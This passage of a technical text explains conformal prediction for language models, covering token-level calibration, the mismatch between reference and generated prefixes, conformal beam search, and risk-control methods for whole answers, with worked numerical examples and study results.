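Calibration made little difference to the quality of the text. Ravfogel and colleagues used the 350-million-parameter OPT model to continue 1,000 prompts. On MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing and has a maximum of 1, their method scored 0.933 and ordinary nucleus sampling scored 0.920. On BERTScore, which compares each text with a reference, their method scored 0.840 and ordinary nucleus sampling scored 0.843.

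Ulmer and colleagues found similarly small differences. With the same OPT model, nearest neighbours scored 0.92 on MAUVE, and nucleus sampling and entropy groups both scored 0.91. For German-to-English translation with the smaller M2M100 model, they used BLEU, which counts the words and phrases a translation shares with a reference. All three methods scored between 27.6 and 27.7, and beam search scored 28.5.

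The low sampling temperature makes the translation result less surprising. Ulmer and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, which raises every probability to the tenth power before rescaling. A token half as probable as the most probable one is then drawn only about a thousandth as often. Unlikely tokens are almost never chosen, so including them in a large prediction set hardly affects the translation.

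### A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens

Large vocabularies make adaptive prediction sets long, as the 1,000 classes of ImageNet already did. Kotla and Kotla (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, studied this problem with Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. They took questions about short passages from the SQuAD dataset and predicted only the first token of each answer, so each data point was a question rather than a token in running text. They calibrated on 3,000 questions and tested on 2,000.

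Standard adaptive prediction sets had 91.2% coverage but contained 847 tokens on average. To shorten them, Kotla and Kotla first removed about 200,000 tokens from consideration. Some were control codes or unused placeholders, and the others had never received a probability above 0.00001 in 1,000 separate examples. This reduced the average set to 142 tokens, with 90.8% coverage.

If this step removes the correct token, the prediction set cannot contain it. If 1% of correct tokens were lost this way, Kotla and Kotla's theorem would still guarantee 89.1% coverage (99% of 90%). Calibration can preserve the full 90% if the calibration set includes these cases with the worst possible score.

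They then sharpened the remaining probabilities with a temperature of 0.1. This keeps the tokens in the same order but moves the cut-off, because the many improbable tokens no longer contribute to the running total. The average set shrank to 4.3 tokens, with 89.7% coverage. After "The capital of France is", for example, the set contained "Paris", "the", "a" and "located". All four could begin a sensible continuation, but only the token in the reference answer counts towards coverage.

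Some of the other figures do not fit the theory. With sharpening but without removing any tokens, coverage was only 76.4%, and with a temperature of 0.05 it was 72.3%. Recalculating the threshold should bring coverage back to about 90% for any fixed score, and with this many cases chance would seldom move it by more than two points. Kotla and Kotla seem not to have recalculated the threshold for these results, or there was some other error. They also chose the temperature on the calibration set, but with only five candidates and 3,000 questions this should have had little effect.

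In their breakdown by confidence, coverage was 91.3% when the correct token had more than half the probability. Such a token always ranks first, so a set that misses it must be empty. Nearly 9% of the sets in this group were therefore empty, even though the model's first choice was right.

Kotla and Kotla then applied the settings from SQuAD to WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, where the model predicted the next token after 256 tokens of text. Coverage was 88.4%, with 6.7 tokens per set. Recalibration on WikiText-103 raised coverage to 90.1% and reduced the sets to 5.9 tokens. The 88.4% is close to the target, but the theory did not guarantee it because the questions and the articles are not exchangeable. Recalibration must also have involved more than a new threshold, because with the same score and the same test cases, a threshold that raises coverage cannot make the sets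 smaller.

### Older models and the size of the sets

All these models are small and old by the standards of 2026, and the measurements of OPT's overconfidence are weak evidence about current models. The coverage guarantee, however, holds for any model.

Model quality affects the size of the sets, since a model that ranks the correct token higher needs fewer tokens to reach the same coverage. The score also matters. Kotla and Kotla reduced the average set from 847 tokens to 142 with the same model by leaving out tokens that almost never occur. There is a limit to how much a better model can shrink the sets, because a writer often has several good ways to continue a sentence, and no model can predict with certainty which one the writer chose.

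### Correct text at every step

In all four studies, the researchers measured coverage with human-written text as the model's input. Ulmer and colleagues, for example, fed the model the reference text up to each position and checked whether the set contained the next reference token. When they let the models write freely, they could measure only the quality of the text, because there was no correct next token to look for in the prediction set.

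## Why calibration on reference text does not carry over to generated text

Suppose a developer has 1,000 human-written texts of 500 tokens each. She runs a language model over them with reference prefixes, computes a nonconformity score at all 500,000 positions, and sets a threshold for 90% coverage. She then lets the model write freely, drawing each token from the prediction set. She can't conclude that every set has a 90% chance of containing the correct token, for several separate reasons, some much easier to address than others.

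### Texts are the exchangeable units

Tokens from the same text tend to be similar in difficulty. A list of chemical compounds is hard to predict throughout and a standard rental contract is easy throughout, so swapping one token and its prefix between the two would change the joint distribution of the scores. Whole texts are exchangeable if the developer drew them at random from one source. In that case, she has 1,000 exchangeable texts rather than 500,000 exchangeable tokens.

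One remedy is to calibrate on a single position picked at random from each text. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018) proposed this in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* for grouped data, such as several observations of each patient. The usual guarantee then holds for a random position in a new text, no matter how strongly the tokens within a text depend on each other.

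Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, keep all observations and weight each by the inverse of its group's size, so long texts count no more than short ones. They prove that coverage is at least 1 − α and, without ties, at most 1 − α + 2/(K + 1), where K is the number of calibration groups. The theorem also requires the observations within a group to be exchangeable. Tokens in reading order are not exchangeable, but listing each text's positions in random order, each with its own prefix, meets the condition.

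Even treating all 500,000 scores as separate cases lowers average coverage only slightly. If the texts are equally long, another result by Lee and colleagues limits the loss to 0.9/1,001, or 0.09 percentage points. But it would make the threshold seem more precise than it is, as counting Eye2Gene's images would. Coverage would have a standard deviation of 0.04 points with 500,000 independent tokens and 0.95 points with 1,000 tokens from separate texts. With every token of 1,000 texts, the standard deviation is between these two values, depending on how alike the tokens within a text are. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues with 50 calibration groups of five observations, the standard deviation was about 3.1 points with all the observations and 5.6 points with one per group.

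Calibrating on more texts solves this problem. But the resulting guarantee is narrow, because it applies to a random position in a new reference text. It would hold even if the sets always contained the correct token at the first 450 positions of a 500-token text and never at the last 50.

### The fast-mixing reply

Ravfogel and colleagues had a different answer to dependence, which was that distant parts of a text are nearly independent. *Predictive inference for time series* strengthens this argument with a limit that allows for a model's memory. If the model looks back L steps in a stationary sequence of n cases, coverage falls by at most

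(τ + L)/(n − L + 1) + 2β(τ),

where β(τ) is again the dependence that remains after τ steps. Suppose dependence between tokens vanished after 10,000 steps and the model looked back 2,000. For 500,000 tokens the limit would be 2.4 percentage points, compared with about 14 for the older result, which ignored the model's memory. For a model that looks back 131,000 tokens, however, the new limit is more than 35 points.

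The measurements by Lufkin and colleagues already made such fast mixing doubtful. They suggest that dependence in text fades as a power of distance. *Autocorrelations Decay in Texts and Applicability Limits of Language Models* (2023) cites a theorem that no Markov process, in which the next state depends only on the current one, can produce this kind of decay. Ravfogel and colleagues had based their mixing argument on Markov chains. The measurements do support the theory's other assumption, stationarity, because preceding text helped the models about equally a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through a document.

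Even fast mixing would help only with human text. The theorem assumes that the new case continues the same sequence as the calibration cases, but text the model generates comes from a different source.

### When the model chooses the prefix

Suppose 90% of reference texts begin with token A and 10% with token B. At the second step, the prediction sets contain the correct token 98% of the time after A and 18% of the time after B. Coverage on reference text is

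0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.90,

which is on target. Now a decoder writes the first token, and it picks B 40% of the time. Coverage at the second step becomes

0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.18 = 0.66.

The threshold and the sets after each token are the same. A million more reference texts would not help, because they would give the same threshold.

Coverage can also rise. A decoder that always picks the more probable token starts every text with A and gets 98% coverage. If a model matched human writing perfectly and the program sampled from its unaltered probabilities, the generated texts would be exchangeable with the reference texts and coverage would stay at 90%. But a low temperature or a top-p cut-off changes the mix of prefixes even for a perfect model.

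*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) describes the mismatch between reference prefixes and the model's own prefixes as covariate shift. The term fits the example exactly, since only the proportions of A and B have changed.

It is less clear how large the shift is in practice. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found that the entropy of GPT-2's next-word probabilities drifted as it generated text, whereas it would have stayed constant in a perfectly calibrated model. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) measured the entropy mismatch in models with up to 70 billion parameters, and describes how one unfamiliar token in the prefix can disrupt the steps that follow. Such drift matters here because Ravfogel and colleagues found that coverage varied considerably with entropy. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of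 LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) shows that, in the worst case, the mismatch can grow without limit over long texts even when the model is nearly accurate on reference text.

Other experiments found little harm. *S²LMR* (2026) describes a system that retrieves a chain of passages one at a time. On documents of the usual length, training it on correct earlier passages worked about as well as training it on its own predicted ones, and on longer documents it worked better. The effect may depend on the kind of data. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) reports a considerable drop in quality when a model continues from its own audio tokens, but cites evidence that such errors matter less for text. These experiments measured accuracy or quality, not coverage, so they cannot show whether a 90% prediction set still contains the correct answer at least 90% of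 the time.

### The product of the likelihood ratios

If the developer knows both sets of proportions, she can correct the A/B example by weighting. Texts that begin with A get the weight 0.6/0.9 = 2/3, and texts that begin with B get 0.4/0.1 = 4. The weighted threshold restores 90% coverage at the second step. Even if the new sets always contain the correct token after A, they must contain it at least 75% of the time after B, so they will be much larger than before.

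The average weight is 1, and the average squared weight is 0.9 × (2/3)² + 0.1 × 4² = 2. The effective sample size is therefore half the actual one, or 500 for 1,000 texts.

That is affordable for one step, but the likelihood ratio of a longer prefix is a product with one factor per token:

w(x₁, …, xₜ) = [q(x₁)/p(x₁)] · [q(x₂ | x₁)/p(x₂ | x₁)] · … · [q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)/p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)].

Here q is the decoder's probability and p is the probability in reference text. With ten independent choices like the one between A and B, the average squared weight is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so the effective sample size is 1/1,024 of the actual one. The developer would then need 1,024,000 texts for an effective sample size of 1,000. Ten more such choices would raise the number of texts needed to more than a billion.

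Small differences also compound. If the average squared weight were only 1.01 at each step, the product over 500 independent steps would be about 145, and 1,000 texts would have an effective sample size of about seven, fewer than the nine needed for a 90% target.

The weights are also hard to know. The program can compute q because it runs the decoder, but p is the probability that human writers would choose each token, which the language model was trained to estimate. Using the model's estimate for p would assume that the estimate is already correct.

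The problems so far can be overcome, although this can become exponentially harder as the text gets longer. But no method that uses only reference text can offer a useful guarantee for prefixes that never occur in it, such as the endless repetitions that Holtzman and colleagues got from GPT-2, which a human author is unlikely to produce. If two worlds had identical reference texts and differed only in what should come after such a prefix, the developer would have the same calibration data in both and would return the same prediction sets. Those sets could not be right in both worlds unless they contained nearly everything.

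Theories of exposure bias need a similar condition. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) derives a limit on this bias for a model trained on another model's text. It assumes that the learner is at most a fixed number of times as likely as the teacher to produce any given prefix. In the example with ten choices, that number would have to be 4¹⁰, or more than a million.

### Similar hidden states

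Ulmer and colleagues avoid the product of ratios by calibrating on tokens whose hidden states are similar to the current one. This could work well in the A/B example. After B, the method would calibrate mostly on the roughly 100 reference texts that begin with B, and the sets would grow until they covered about 90% of the correct tokens there, no matter how often the decoder picks B.

For longer prefixes, calibration on reference text carries over only if similar hidden states have similar scores whether a person or the model wrote the text. Ulmer and colleagues partly tested this by adding random noise to the model's hidden states while keeping the reference tokens, so that they could still measure coverage. Their prediction sets grew with the noise and coverage stayed fairly close to the target, whereas nucleus sampling lost coverage on web text. This is encouraging, but adding random noise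 is not much like conditioning the model on a fluent false sentence. For a prefix without close neighbours, the prediction set may be the whole vocabulary.

### No correct next token

The 66% figure depends on there being a correct second token after B, even when the decoder wrote B. In free generation, there may not be one. If the reference text has "a small tear in the retina" and the model writes "a small hole", the reference supplies no label for the next token, which could be "in", "near" or the start of a correction. Coverage, P(Y ∈ C(X)), is therefore undefined until Y is specified.

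For the same reason, Ulmer and colleagues could not measure coverage in free writing, and adaptive conformal inference cannot update its working level.

The developer could create labels by showing people the model's own prefixes and recording the next token each person would write. Collecting these labels would be expensive, but with one for each of 1,000 separately generated texts, she could calibrate in the ordinary way for a random position in the model's own text. However, the resulting sets would cover the token a person would add to the model's text, and after a false statement that token may continue the falsehood.

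A cheaper option is an automatic grader, which could mark each candidate token as acceptable or not. Coverage would then mean that the set contains at least one acceptable token. The guarantee would apply to the grader's verdicts, which may be least useful where the model has already made mistakes. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) used two large models as teachers for a model with 4 billion parameters. The teachers were confident when predicting their own text, but on the smaller model's flawed reasoning, they consistently gave its next token a lower probability than the smaller model had. According to the paper, this discouraged the smaller model's choices without effectively guiding it toward better ones.

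### A threshold that changes its own inputs

In the rank proof, the new case's score doesn't depend on the threshold. But if the program draws tokens from the prediction set, the threshold determines which tokens it can choose, and so affects the prefixes and scores that come later.

Suppose the developer calibrates on generated text, with a label for every token she needs. At a threshold of 0.85, the first set contains only A, so every text begins with A. The second set contains the correct token 88% of the time, which is slightly too low. On these texts a threshold of 0.87 would give 90%, so she raises it. But 0.87 also admits B at the first step, and the decoder now picks B 40% of the time. If the sets cover only 18% of correct tokens after B, coverage at the second step is

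0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.18 = 0.61.

After the sets were made larger for every given prefix, coverage fell from 88% to 61%. Recalibrating on the new texts would give another threshold, which might change the texts again.

Other settings have the same effect. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) shows that changes in temperature or in quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, can break exchangeability even when the questions and the trained model stay the same. Researchers usually calibrate and test with identical settings, so their experiments do not reveal the problem.

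A developer can instead choose a list of candidate thresholds beforehand and generate a fresh batch of texts with each. The threshold is fixed within a batch, so the texts are exchangeable with future ones generated the same way. With 20 candidates and 1,000 independent texts for each, a standard bound limits the error in all 20 coverage estimates to about 5.2 percentage points, with 90% confidence. The developer can then use any threshold that achieved at least 95.2% coverage. This takes 20,000 labelled texts, and the only thresholds that pass may be ones that produce very large prediction sets. Methods that model the shift a system causes by its own choices are meant to need less data.

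### Fresh calibration on generated text

Keeping the threshold out of generation is simpler. The developer fixes the model and the decoder, runs them on calibration prompts, and treats each prompt together with its complete output as one case. A new prompt from the same source, with its output, is exchangeable with these cases. The calibration texts already contain the model's own prefixes, including its mistakes, so the developer doesn't need likelihood ratios.

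*Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) follows this approach for question answering. It samples several responses to each question from the deployed model, groups those with the same meaning, and uses the threshold to decide which finished answers to return. *Conf-Gen* (2026) covers generated sequences of different lengths. Its guarantee holds if the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable and the rules for constructing and judging outputs do not depend on those runs.

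Someone still has to decide which answers are correct, but judging a finished answer is often easier than judging a token. A grader can check the result of a sum without deciding what the seventeenth token should have been. Still, *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) points out that a correct answer can take many equivalent forms, and that a score based on the likelihood of all of them would be intractable.

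The model may also fail to produce any correct answer among its samples. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) notes that the usual nonconformity score is then undefined. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) guarantees coverage only for questions where at least one sampled answer matches the reference. If that is true of 80% of questions, 90% coverage among them is 72% coverage overall. *Beyond Surface Statistics* keeps the questions with no correct sample in the calibration set, because removing them would change its distribution. The user then has to accept a minimum error rate, about 20% in this example.

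Fresh calibration applies only to the system that produced the calibration texts. Lu (2026) argues in *One Probability, Two Roles* that anyone making a claim about long-run frequencies must specify what counts as a repetition and what stays fixed. Here a repetition is a new prompt from the same source, and the model, decoder and settings stay fixed. Updating the model or changing the temperature therefore calls for new calibration texts, or at least a check of the old threshold.

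A conversation can break exchangeability even if the system never changes. The user's second question depends on the first answer, so prompts and answers from one conversation are dependent, much like tokens from one text. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) therefore proposes analysing whole interactions instead of separate prompts and responses. For calibration, 1,000 conversations with 20 answers each would count as 1,000 cases, not 20,000.

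## 2023–2025: beam search with a threshold at every step

Beam search keeps several partial texts, so it can delay a choice that a program drawing one token from each prediction set must make at every step. *Conformal Autoregressive Generation* (Deutschmann, Alberts and Rodríguez Martínez, 2023) describes two ways to use beam search to build sets of complete sequences with a coverage guarantee. The first trims the output of an ordinary beam search. The second replaces the fixed number of partial texts with a threshold at every step.

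### Trimming an ordinary beam

A trimmed list can contain the correct sequence only if the full list did, so its coverage is a product:

P(correct sequence in trimmed list) = P(in beam) × P(survives trimming, given that it is in the beam).

To control the second factor, Deutschmann and colleagues calibrate only on cases where the beam found the correct sequence, much as Vovk calibrated spam separately from genuine email. Their score is the model's probability for a sequence divided by the sequence's length. High scores are good here, so the threshold is a minimum. With a 95% target, trimming removes on average at most 5% of the correct sequences the beam found. The model and the beam width determine the first factor, so Deutschmann and colleagues estimate it from the calibration cases and use a lower confidence limit.

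One of their tasks was to predict the product of a chemical reaction. A beam of five sequences contained the correct product 64.1% of the time. After trimming with a 95% target, the guaranteed coverage was 60.2% and the measured coverage was 60.8%. A beam of ten contained the correct product 69.9% of the time, and trimming reduced this to 66.3%. A user who wants 90% coverage cannot get it from either beam. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* describes the same limit for sets chosen from a list of candidate answers.

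### Removing sequences step by step

The other method, dynamic conformal beam search, lets the user choose the coverage in advance. It calibrates as follows:

1. Start with n calibration pairs, each consisting of an input and its correct output sequence.
2. Score the first token of every correct sequence. Remove the k₁ sequences with the lowest scores, where k₁ is (n + 1)α rounded down, and take the highest score removed as the first threshold.
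3. Score the first two tokens of each remaining sequence, and find the second threshold in the same way from this smaller group.
4. Continue up to a maximum length of L tokens.

For a new input, the program keeps every first token whose score reaches the first threshold. It extends each of these with every possible next token, keeps every two-token sequence whose score reaches the second threshold, and so on until all the sequences have ended or reached L tokens.

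Suppose the input is 47 + 38, each digit is a token, and the score is the probability of the sequence so far. The model tends to omit the carry, so it gives "7" a probability of 0.5 and "8" a probability of 0.4. A threshold of 0.2 at the first step keeps both. At the second step, "75" has a probability of 0.45, "85" has 0.35, and every other sequence has less than 0.05. A threshold of 0.1 therefore leaves the set {75, 85}. Always taking the most likely token would have selected "7" at the first step and excluded the correct answer, 85.

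### Why the method is valid

The answer 85 is in the set because 0.4 is at least 0.2 and 0.35 is at least 0.1. The program keeps every continuation that passes, so a sequence is in the final set exactly when each of its prefixes reaches the threshold for that prefix's length, regardless of the other sequences.

This removes the mismatch between reference prefixes and the model's own. Along the correct sequence, the model scores each token after the same correct prefix as it would in calibration, and the thresholds don't change these scores. The program also extends wrong prefixes such as "7". The model's scores after them may be nothing like those in the calibration data, but these extensions can only make the set larger.

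A beam of fixed width keeps or discards a prefix based on how its score compares with those of the other prefixes. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that a beam of width b discards the best prefix only if at least b other prefixes match or exceed its score. A wider beam makes this less likely, but the user cannot set the probability directly.

The exchangeable unit is the whole input-output pair, so the guarantee holds even when the tokens of an answer depend on each other. It applies to the finished set, and no longer holds if a user takes only the highest-scoring sequence.

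### The guarantee and its decay

If the scores have no ties, the new correct sequence passes the first threshold with probability 1 − k₁/(n + 1), by the rank proof. If it passes, it is exchangeable with the n − k₁ calibration sequences that also passed, so the same argument applies to the second step. Multiplying the two probabilities gives

(n + 1 − k₁)/(n + 1) × (n + 1 − k₁ − k₂)/(n + 1 − k₁) = 1 − (k₁ + k₂)/(n + 1).

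The intermediate terms cancel at every further step, so after L steps the probability of passing them all is

1 − (k₁ + … + k_L)/(n + 1) ≥ (1 − α)^L.

The inequality holds because each step removes at most a share α of the cases still present. With 99 calibration sequences and α = 0.1, three steps remove 10, 9 and 8 sequences. The exact figure is 73%, just above the bound of 0.9³ = 72.9%.

The idea is older than conformal prediction. In *Non-Parametric Estimation II. Statistically Equivalent Blocks and Tolerance Regions*, Tukey (1947) gave many new ways to form statistically equivalent blocks. Each step of the method cuts off some of these blocks. For independent cases, the coverage with one calibration set again follows a Beta distribution. In *Sequentially Determined Statistically Equivalent Blocks*, Fraser (1951) showed that the rule for cutting off a block can depend on the blocks already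 removed.

A simpler approach would calibrate every step on all n sequences and add up the error rates, which guarantees coverage of at least 1 − Lα. For 50 steps with α = 0.01, this bound is 50%, while the product bound, (1 − α)^L, is 60.5%. The product bound comes from recalibrating each step on the sequences that survived the earlier steps, and it doesn't assume that errors at different steps are independent. The two bounds nearly agree when the total error is small. For 1,000 steps with α = 0.0001, they are 90% and 90.5%.

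Actual coverage also decays, not just the proven lower bound, because each step's threshold is calibrated only on the sequences that survived the earlier steps and so removes a further share of them. If thresholds were instead calibrated on all n sequences, and the same difficult sequences failed at every step, those sequences would be lost only once and total coverage could stay near 1 − α.

### Additions and chemical reactions

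Deutschmann and colleagues tested the method on two tasks with small models from T5, a family of Google language models that turn one sequence into another. The first was adding two whole numbers, with answers of up to five tokens. The second was the reaction task, where the model writes the product molecule as a string of up to 50 tokens. They repeated the addition experiments 120 times and the reaction experiments 50 times, with different calibration and test cases each time.

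| Task | Target per step | Guarantee | Measured coverage | Average number of sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additions | 95% | 77.4% | 82.3% | 1.8 |
| Additions | 98% | 90.4% | 92.4% | 4.8 |
| Additions | 99% | 95.1% | 96.1% | 10.4 |
| Reactions | 99% | 60.5% | 69.3% | 4.1 |
| Reactions | 99.5% | 77.8% | 80.6% | 47 |

Measured coverage exceeded the guarantee in every row. The researchers attribute the excess to cases where decoding ended before the maximum length, so the correct sequence had fewer thresholds to pass.

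For reactions at 99% per step, the dynamic method kept about four sequences on average and achieved nearly the same coverage as an ordinary beam of ten. For additions, the ordinary beam did better, reaching 96.1% coverage with five sequences where the dynamic method needed 10.4. But large dynamic sets were a much more reliable sign that the correct sequence ranked low than the sizes of trimmed beams were.

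Raising the per-step level from 99% to 99.5% increased coverage of reactions by 11 percentage points and made the sets 11 times as large. Nothing limits their size, and a significant fraction contained more than 100 sequences. On average they were 25 times as long as a ranked list that stopped at the correct product. A chemist might check four candidate molecules, but checking 47 would take a lot of laboratory work. Zhang, Li and Bastani (2024) also warn in *Conformal Structured Prediction* that sets of many sequences are hard to interpret. They propose sets with a compact structure, such as a few broad categories that stand for all the specific labels under them.

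### A thousand tokens

A thousand tokens is an ordinary length for a chatbot's answer. At 99% per step the guarantee would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. For 90% coverage the error per step has to be

α = 1 − 0.9^(1/1000) ≈ 0.000105.

The first threshold removes (n + 1)α sequences, rounded down. With fewer than about 9,500 calibration sequences, this number is zero, so there is no threshold and every token in the vocabulary passes. With 9,500, each removal shrinks the group, and after a few steps the number to remove rounds down to zero again. Setting a threshold at all 1,000 steps requires about 10,500 sequences. Each threshold is then the lowest score in the remaining group, so a single odd text determines how lenient it is.

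The size of the sets would be a worse problem than the calibration data. If the number of sequences grew by only 1% per step, it would reach about 21,000 by the end.

A single score for the whole sequence avoids the tiny error rates. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), a system that translates instructions into logical formulas step by step, scores each calibration sequence by its worst step. One threshold on that score covers all the steps together with probability at least 1 − α, however many there are, and nine calibration sequences are enough for a finite threshold at 90%. Longer sequences still make the threshold more lenient, because the worst of 1,000 steps is usually worse than the worst of 50, and a more lenient threshold admits more alternatives at every step. Deutschmann and colleagues preferred separate thresholds because the distribution of scores shifts during decoding.

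### Length caps and uneven coverage

The guarantee requires a maximum length, which the researchers knew in both experiments. When the maximum is unknown, they suggest using a high quantile of the lengths in the training data. The quantile should not come from the calibration set, because that would break exchangeability.

A length cap that is too low cuts off long answers, which count as misses beyond those allowed for in (1 − α)^L. Raising the cap weakens the guarantee for answers of every length, because a finished answer still has to pass the later thresholds while other sequences in the beam continue. At 99% per step, raising the cap from 50 to 100 tokens lowers the guarantee from 60.5% to 36.6%.

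Coverage was nearly the same for reaction products of all lengths but varied considerably with the length of the sums. Deutschmann and colleagues recommend grouping sequences of similar length and calibrating each group separately. The length of a new answer is unknown at the start, so the program would first decode using the most lenient of the groups' thresholds at each step. It would then assign each finished sequence to its group and apply that group's thresholds. With 99% coverage per step, sums of up to three tokens would have guaranteed coverage of 97%, instead of the 95.1% for five tokens.

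### One correct output

Every input in these experiments had a single correct output, and a prediction set counts as correct only if it contains exactly that sequence. Deutschmann and colleagues consider the method suited to prediction tasks in the sciences and much less to ordinary language. For a question with many good answers, the set might need thousands of sequences to include the exact wording of the reference, even if the first sequence was already a good answer.

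Beam search has a similar limitation. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, reports that it is effective for translation and summarization, where output length is fairly predictable, but less suitable for dialogue and stories. Sampling whole answers and judging their content suits dialogue and stories better.

### Limiting the error of the whole path

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *COVER*, object to the exponential decay and to using one threshold for all tokens at a step, which tends to exclude rare tokens. Their method, CoVeR, groups tokens whose scores have similar distributions and gives each group its own threshold at each step. Tokens with too few calibration cases share a common group. CoVeR then searches for the strictest thresholds that let at least a share 1 − α of the calibration sequences survive the entire path, with a penalty for errors in each group.

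This condition is how CoVeR avoids (1 − α)^L. CoVeR fixes the error for the whole sequence, and the search determines how that error is divided among the steps. A user of dynamic conformal beam search can also fix the total by choosing a small enough error rate per step, but the rate must then be the same at every step.

CoVeR's theorem is of a different kind. It assumes independent draws from one distribution and a successful grouping of the tokens, and it holds with high probability over calibration sets. With one group per step, it limits the probability of losing the correct sequence to

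α + Σ [√(2v ln(3/δ)/n) + 3 ln(3/δ)/n] + a smaller term,

where the sum runs over all the steps, v is the variance of the misses at a step, and δ is the risk allowed for each step's estimate. Chen and colleagues write that they achieve coverage of 1 − α independently of length. That is true only in the limit of unlimited calibration data, because for any finite n the sum has a term for every step.

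With 10,000 calibration sequences, 50 steps, a 90% target with misses spread evenly across steps, and 90% confidence, the extra terms come to about 21 percentage points, so the theorem guarantees only about 69% coverage. More token groups lower the guarantee further, and at 1,000 steps the upper bound on the error exceeds 100%. With the same 10,000 sequences and an error of 0.21% per step, dynamic conformal beam search guarantees 90% coverage on average. If the sequences are independent, its guarantee at 90% confidence is less than half a percentage point lower.

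CoVeR's proof also has a gap. It treats hits and misses on the calibration sequences as independent draws for fixed thresholds, but the search chose the thresholds using those same sequences. Checking the thresholds on fresh sequences would fix this and remove the dependence on length. If 900 of 1,000 new sequences survived every step, whether there were five or 5,000, coverage would be at least 88.7% with 90% confidence. Chen and colleagues report no experiments, so the size of CoVeR's sets in practice is unknown.

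## 2023–2026: guarantees for whole answers and their claims

When researchers calibrate on finished answers, they assume that cases are exchangeable, where a case is a prompt and everything the system produces for it. The tokens within an answer can depend on each other in any way. A case may include several sampled answers and a grader's verdict on each.

Each calibration case gives one curve, which shows the loss at every possible threshold. The loss measures how bad the result is, such as 1 if a set contains no acceptable answer and 0 otherwise. If the prompts are exchangeable and the system treats them all alike, the curves are exchangeable too. Researchers use two tools to choose a threshold from these curves, and both control the expected loss, or risk.

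### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend split conformal prediction to losses that can take values between a complete hit and a complete miss. One of their examples is finding polyps in images of the gut, where the loss is the share of a polyp's pixels that the model fails to mark. A larger threshold λ marks more pixels, so it can never increase this loss. If Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration case i and B is the largest possible loss, the method takes the smallest λ for which

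(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new case is then at most α. The B stands in for the new case's loss, which is still unknown.

To prove this, suppose we knew the new case's loss curve and chose the smallest λ at which the average of all n + 1 losses was at most α. The new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss would equal that average. The actual method uses the largest possible loss for the new case, so its λ is at least as large, and a larger λ cannot increase the loss.

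With hits and misses as the loss, 1,000 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the formula allows up to 99 misses. The threshold is therefore the 901st smallest score, as in split conformal prediction. For the polyps, the researchers calibrated on 1,000 images and tested on 781. Over 1,000 random splits, the model missed an average of 9.87% of each polyp, against a target of 10%. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) describes a construction that improves any valid rule for choosing λ, again assuming only exchangeable cases.

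### Learn then Test

Conformal risk control needs a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious. It also needs a single threshold, whereas a system that samples answers may have several. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, remove both restrictions by treating calibration as a series of hypothesis tests. The user lists N candidate settings in advance and tests, for each one, the hypothesis that its risk exceeds α. When the loss is 0 or 1, a suitable p-value is

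pⱼ = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ number of failures with setting j),

where Bin(n, α) is the number of failures in n independent trials that each fail with probability α. A small p-value means that a setting with a risk above α would seldom do so well. The simplest version keeps every setting with pⱼ ≤ δ/N, which guarantees that

P(every setting kept has a risk of at most α) ≥ 1 − δ.

Each bad setting passes with probability at most δ/N, so the chance that any of them passes is at most δ. The guarantee holds simultaneously for all the settings that pass, so the user can then use the same calibration data to pick the one with the smallest prediction sets.

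With 1,000 cases, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, a single setting passes if it has at most 87 failures. With 20 settings, the limit falls to 75 for each. Fixed sequence testing keeps the limit at 87 for every setting. The user orders the settings beforehand, usually with the most cautious first, tests each at the full level δ, and stops at the first that does not pass. A poor ordering can end the search early.

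Conformal risk control would allow 99 failures, because it guarantees only that the risk stays within its limit on average over calibration sets. Learn then Test caps at δ the chance of drawing a calibration set that leads to a risk above the limit, but it requires independent cases, not just exchangeable ones. It may also find no valid setting.

### Sampling until the set is good enough

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, use Learn then Test to build sets of complete answers. For each prompt, their program repeats three steps:

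1. Sample an answer from the language model.
2. Reject it if its estimated quality is too low or if it is too similar to an answer already in the set. Otherwise add it.
3. Stop if a confidence score for the whole set is high enough, or after 20 samples.

The quality, similarity and stopping rules each have their own threshold. The thresholds decide which answers the program keeps and when it stops, but they do not change how the model writes any answer, which avoids the problem of a threshold altering its own inputs. The developer can therefore sample 20 answers per calibration prompt once and reuse them to test every combination of thresholds.

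If every sample had the same known probability p of being acceptable, independently of the others, the stopping rule would be simple. The chance that k samples are all wrong is (1 − p)ᵏ, so a 90% chance of at least one acceptable sample takes seven samples when p = 0.3 and 45 when p = 0.05, which is more than the program's limit. In practice p is unknown and differs between prompts, and calibration makes up for this on average.

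Quach and colleagues tested the method on three tasks.

| Task | Model | An answer is acceptable if |
|---|---|---|
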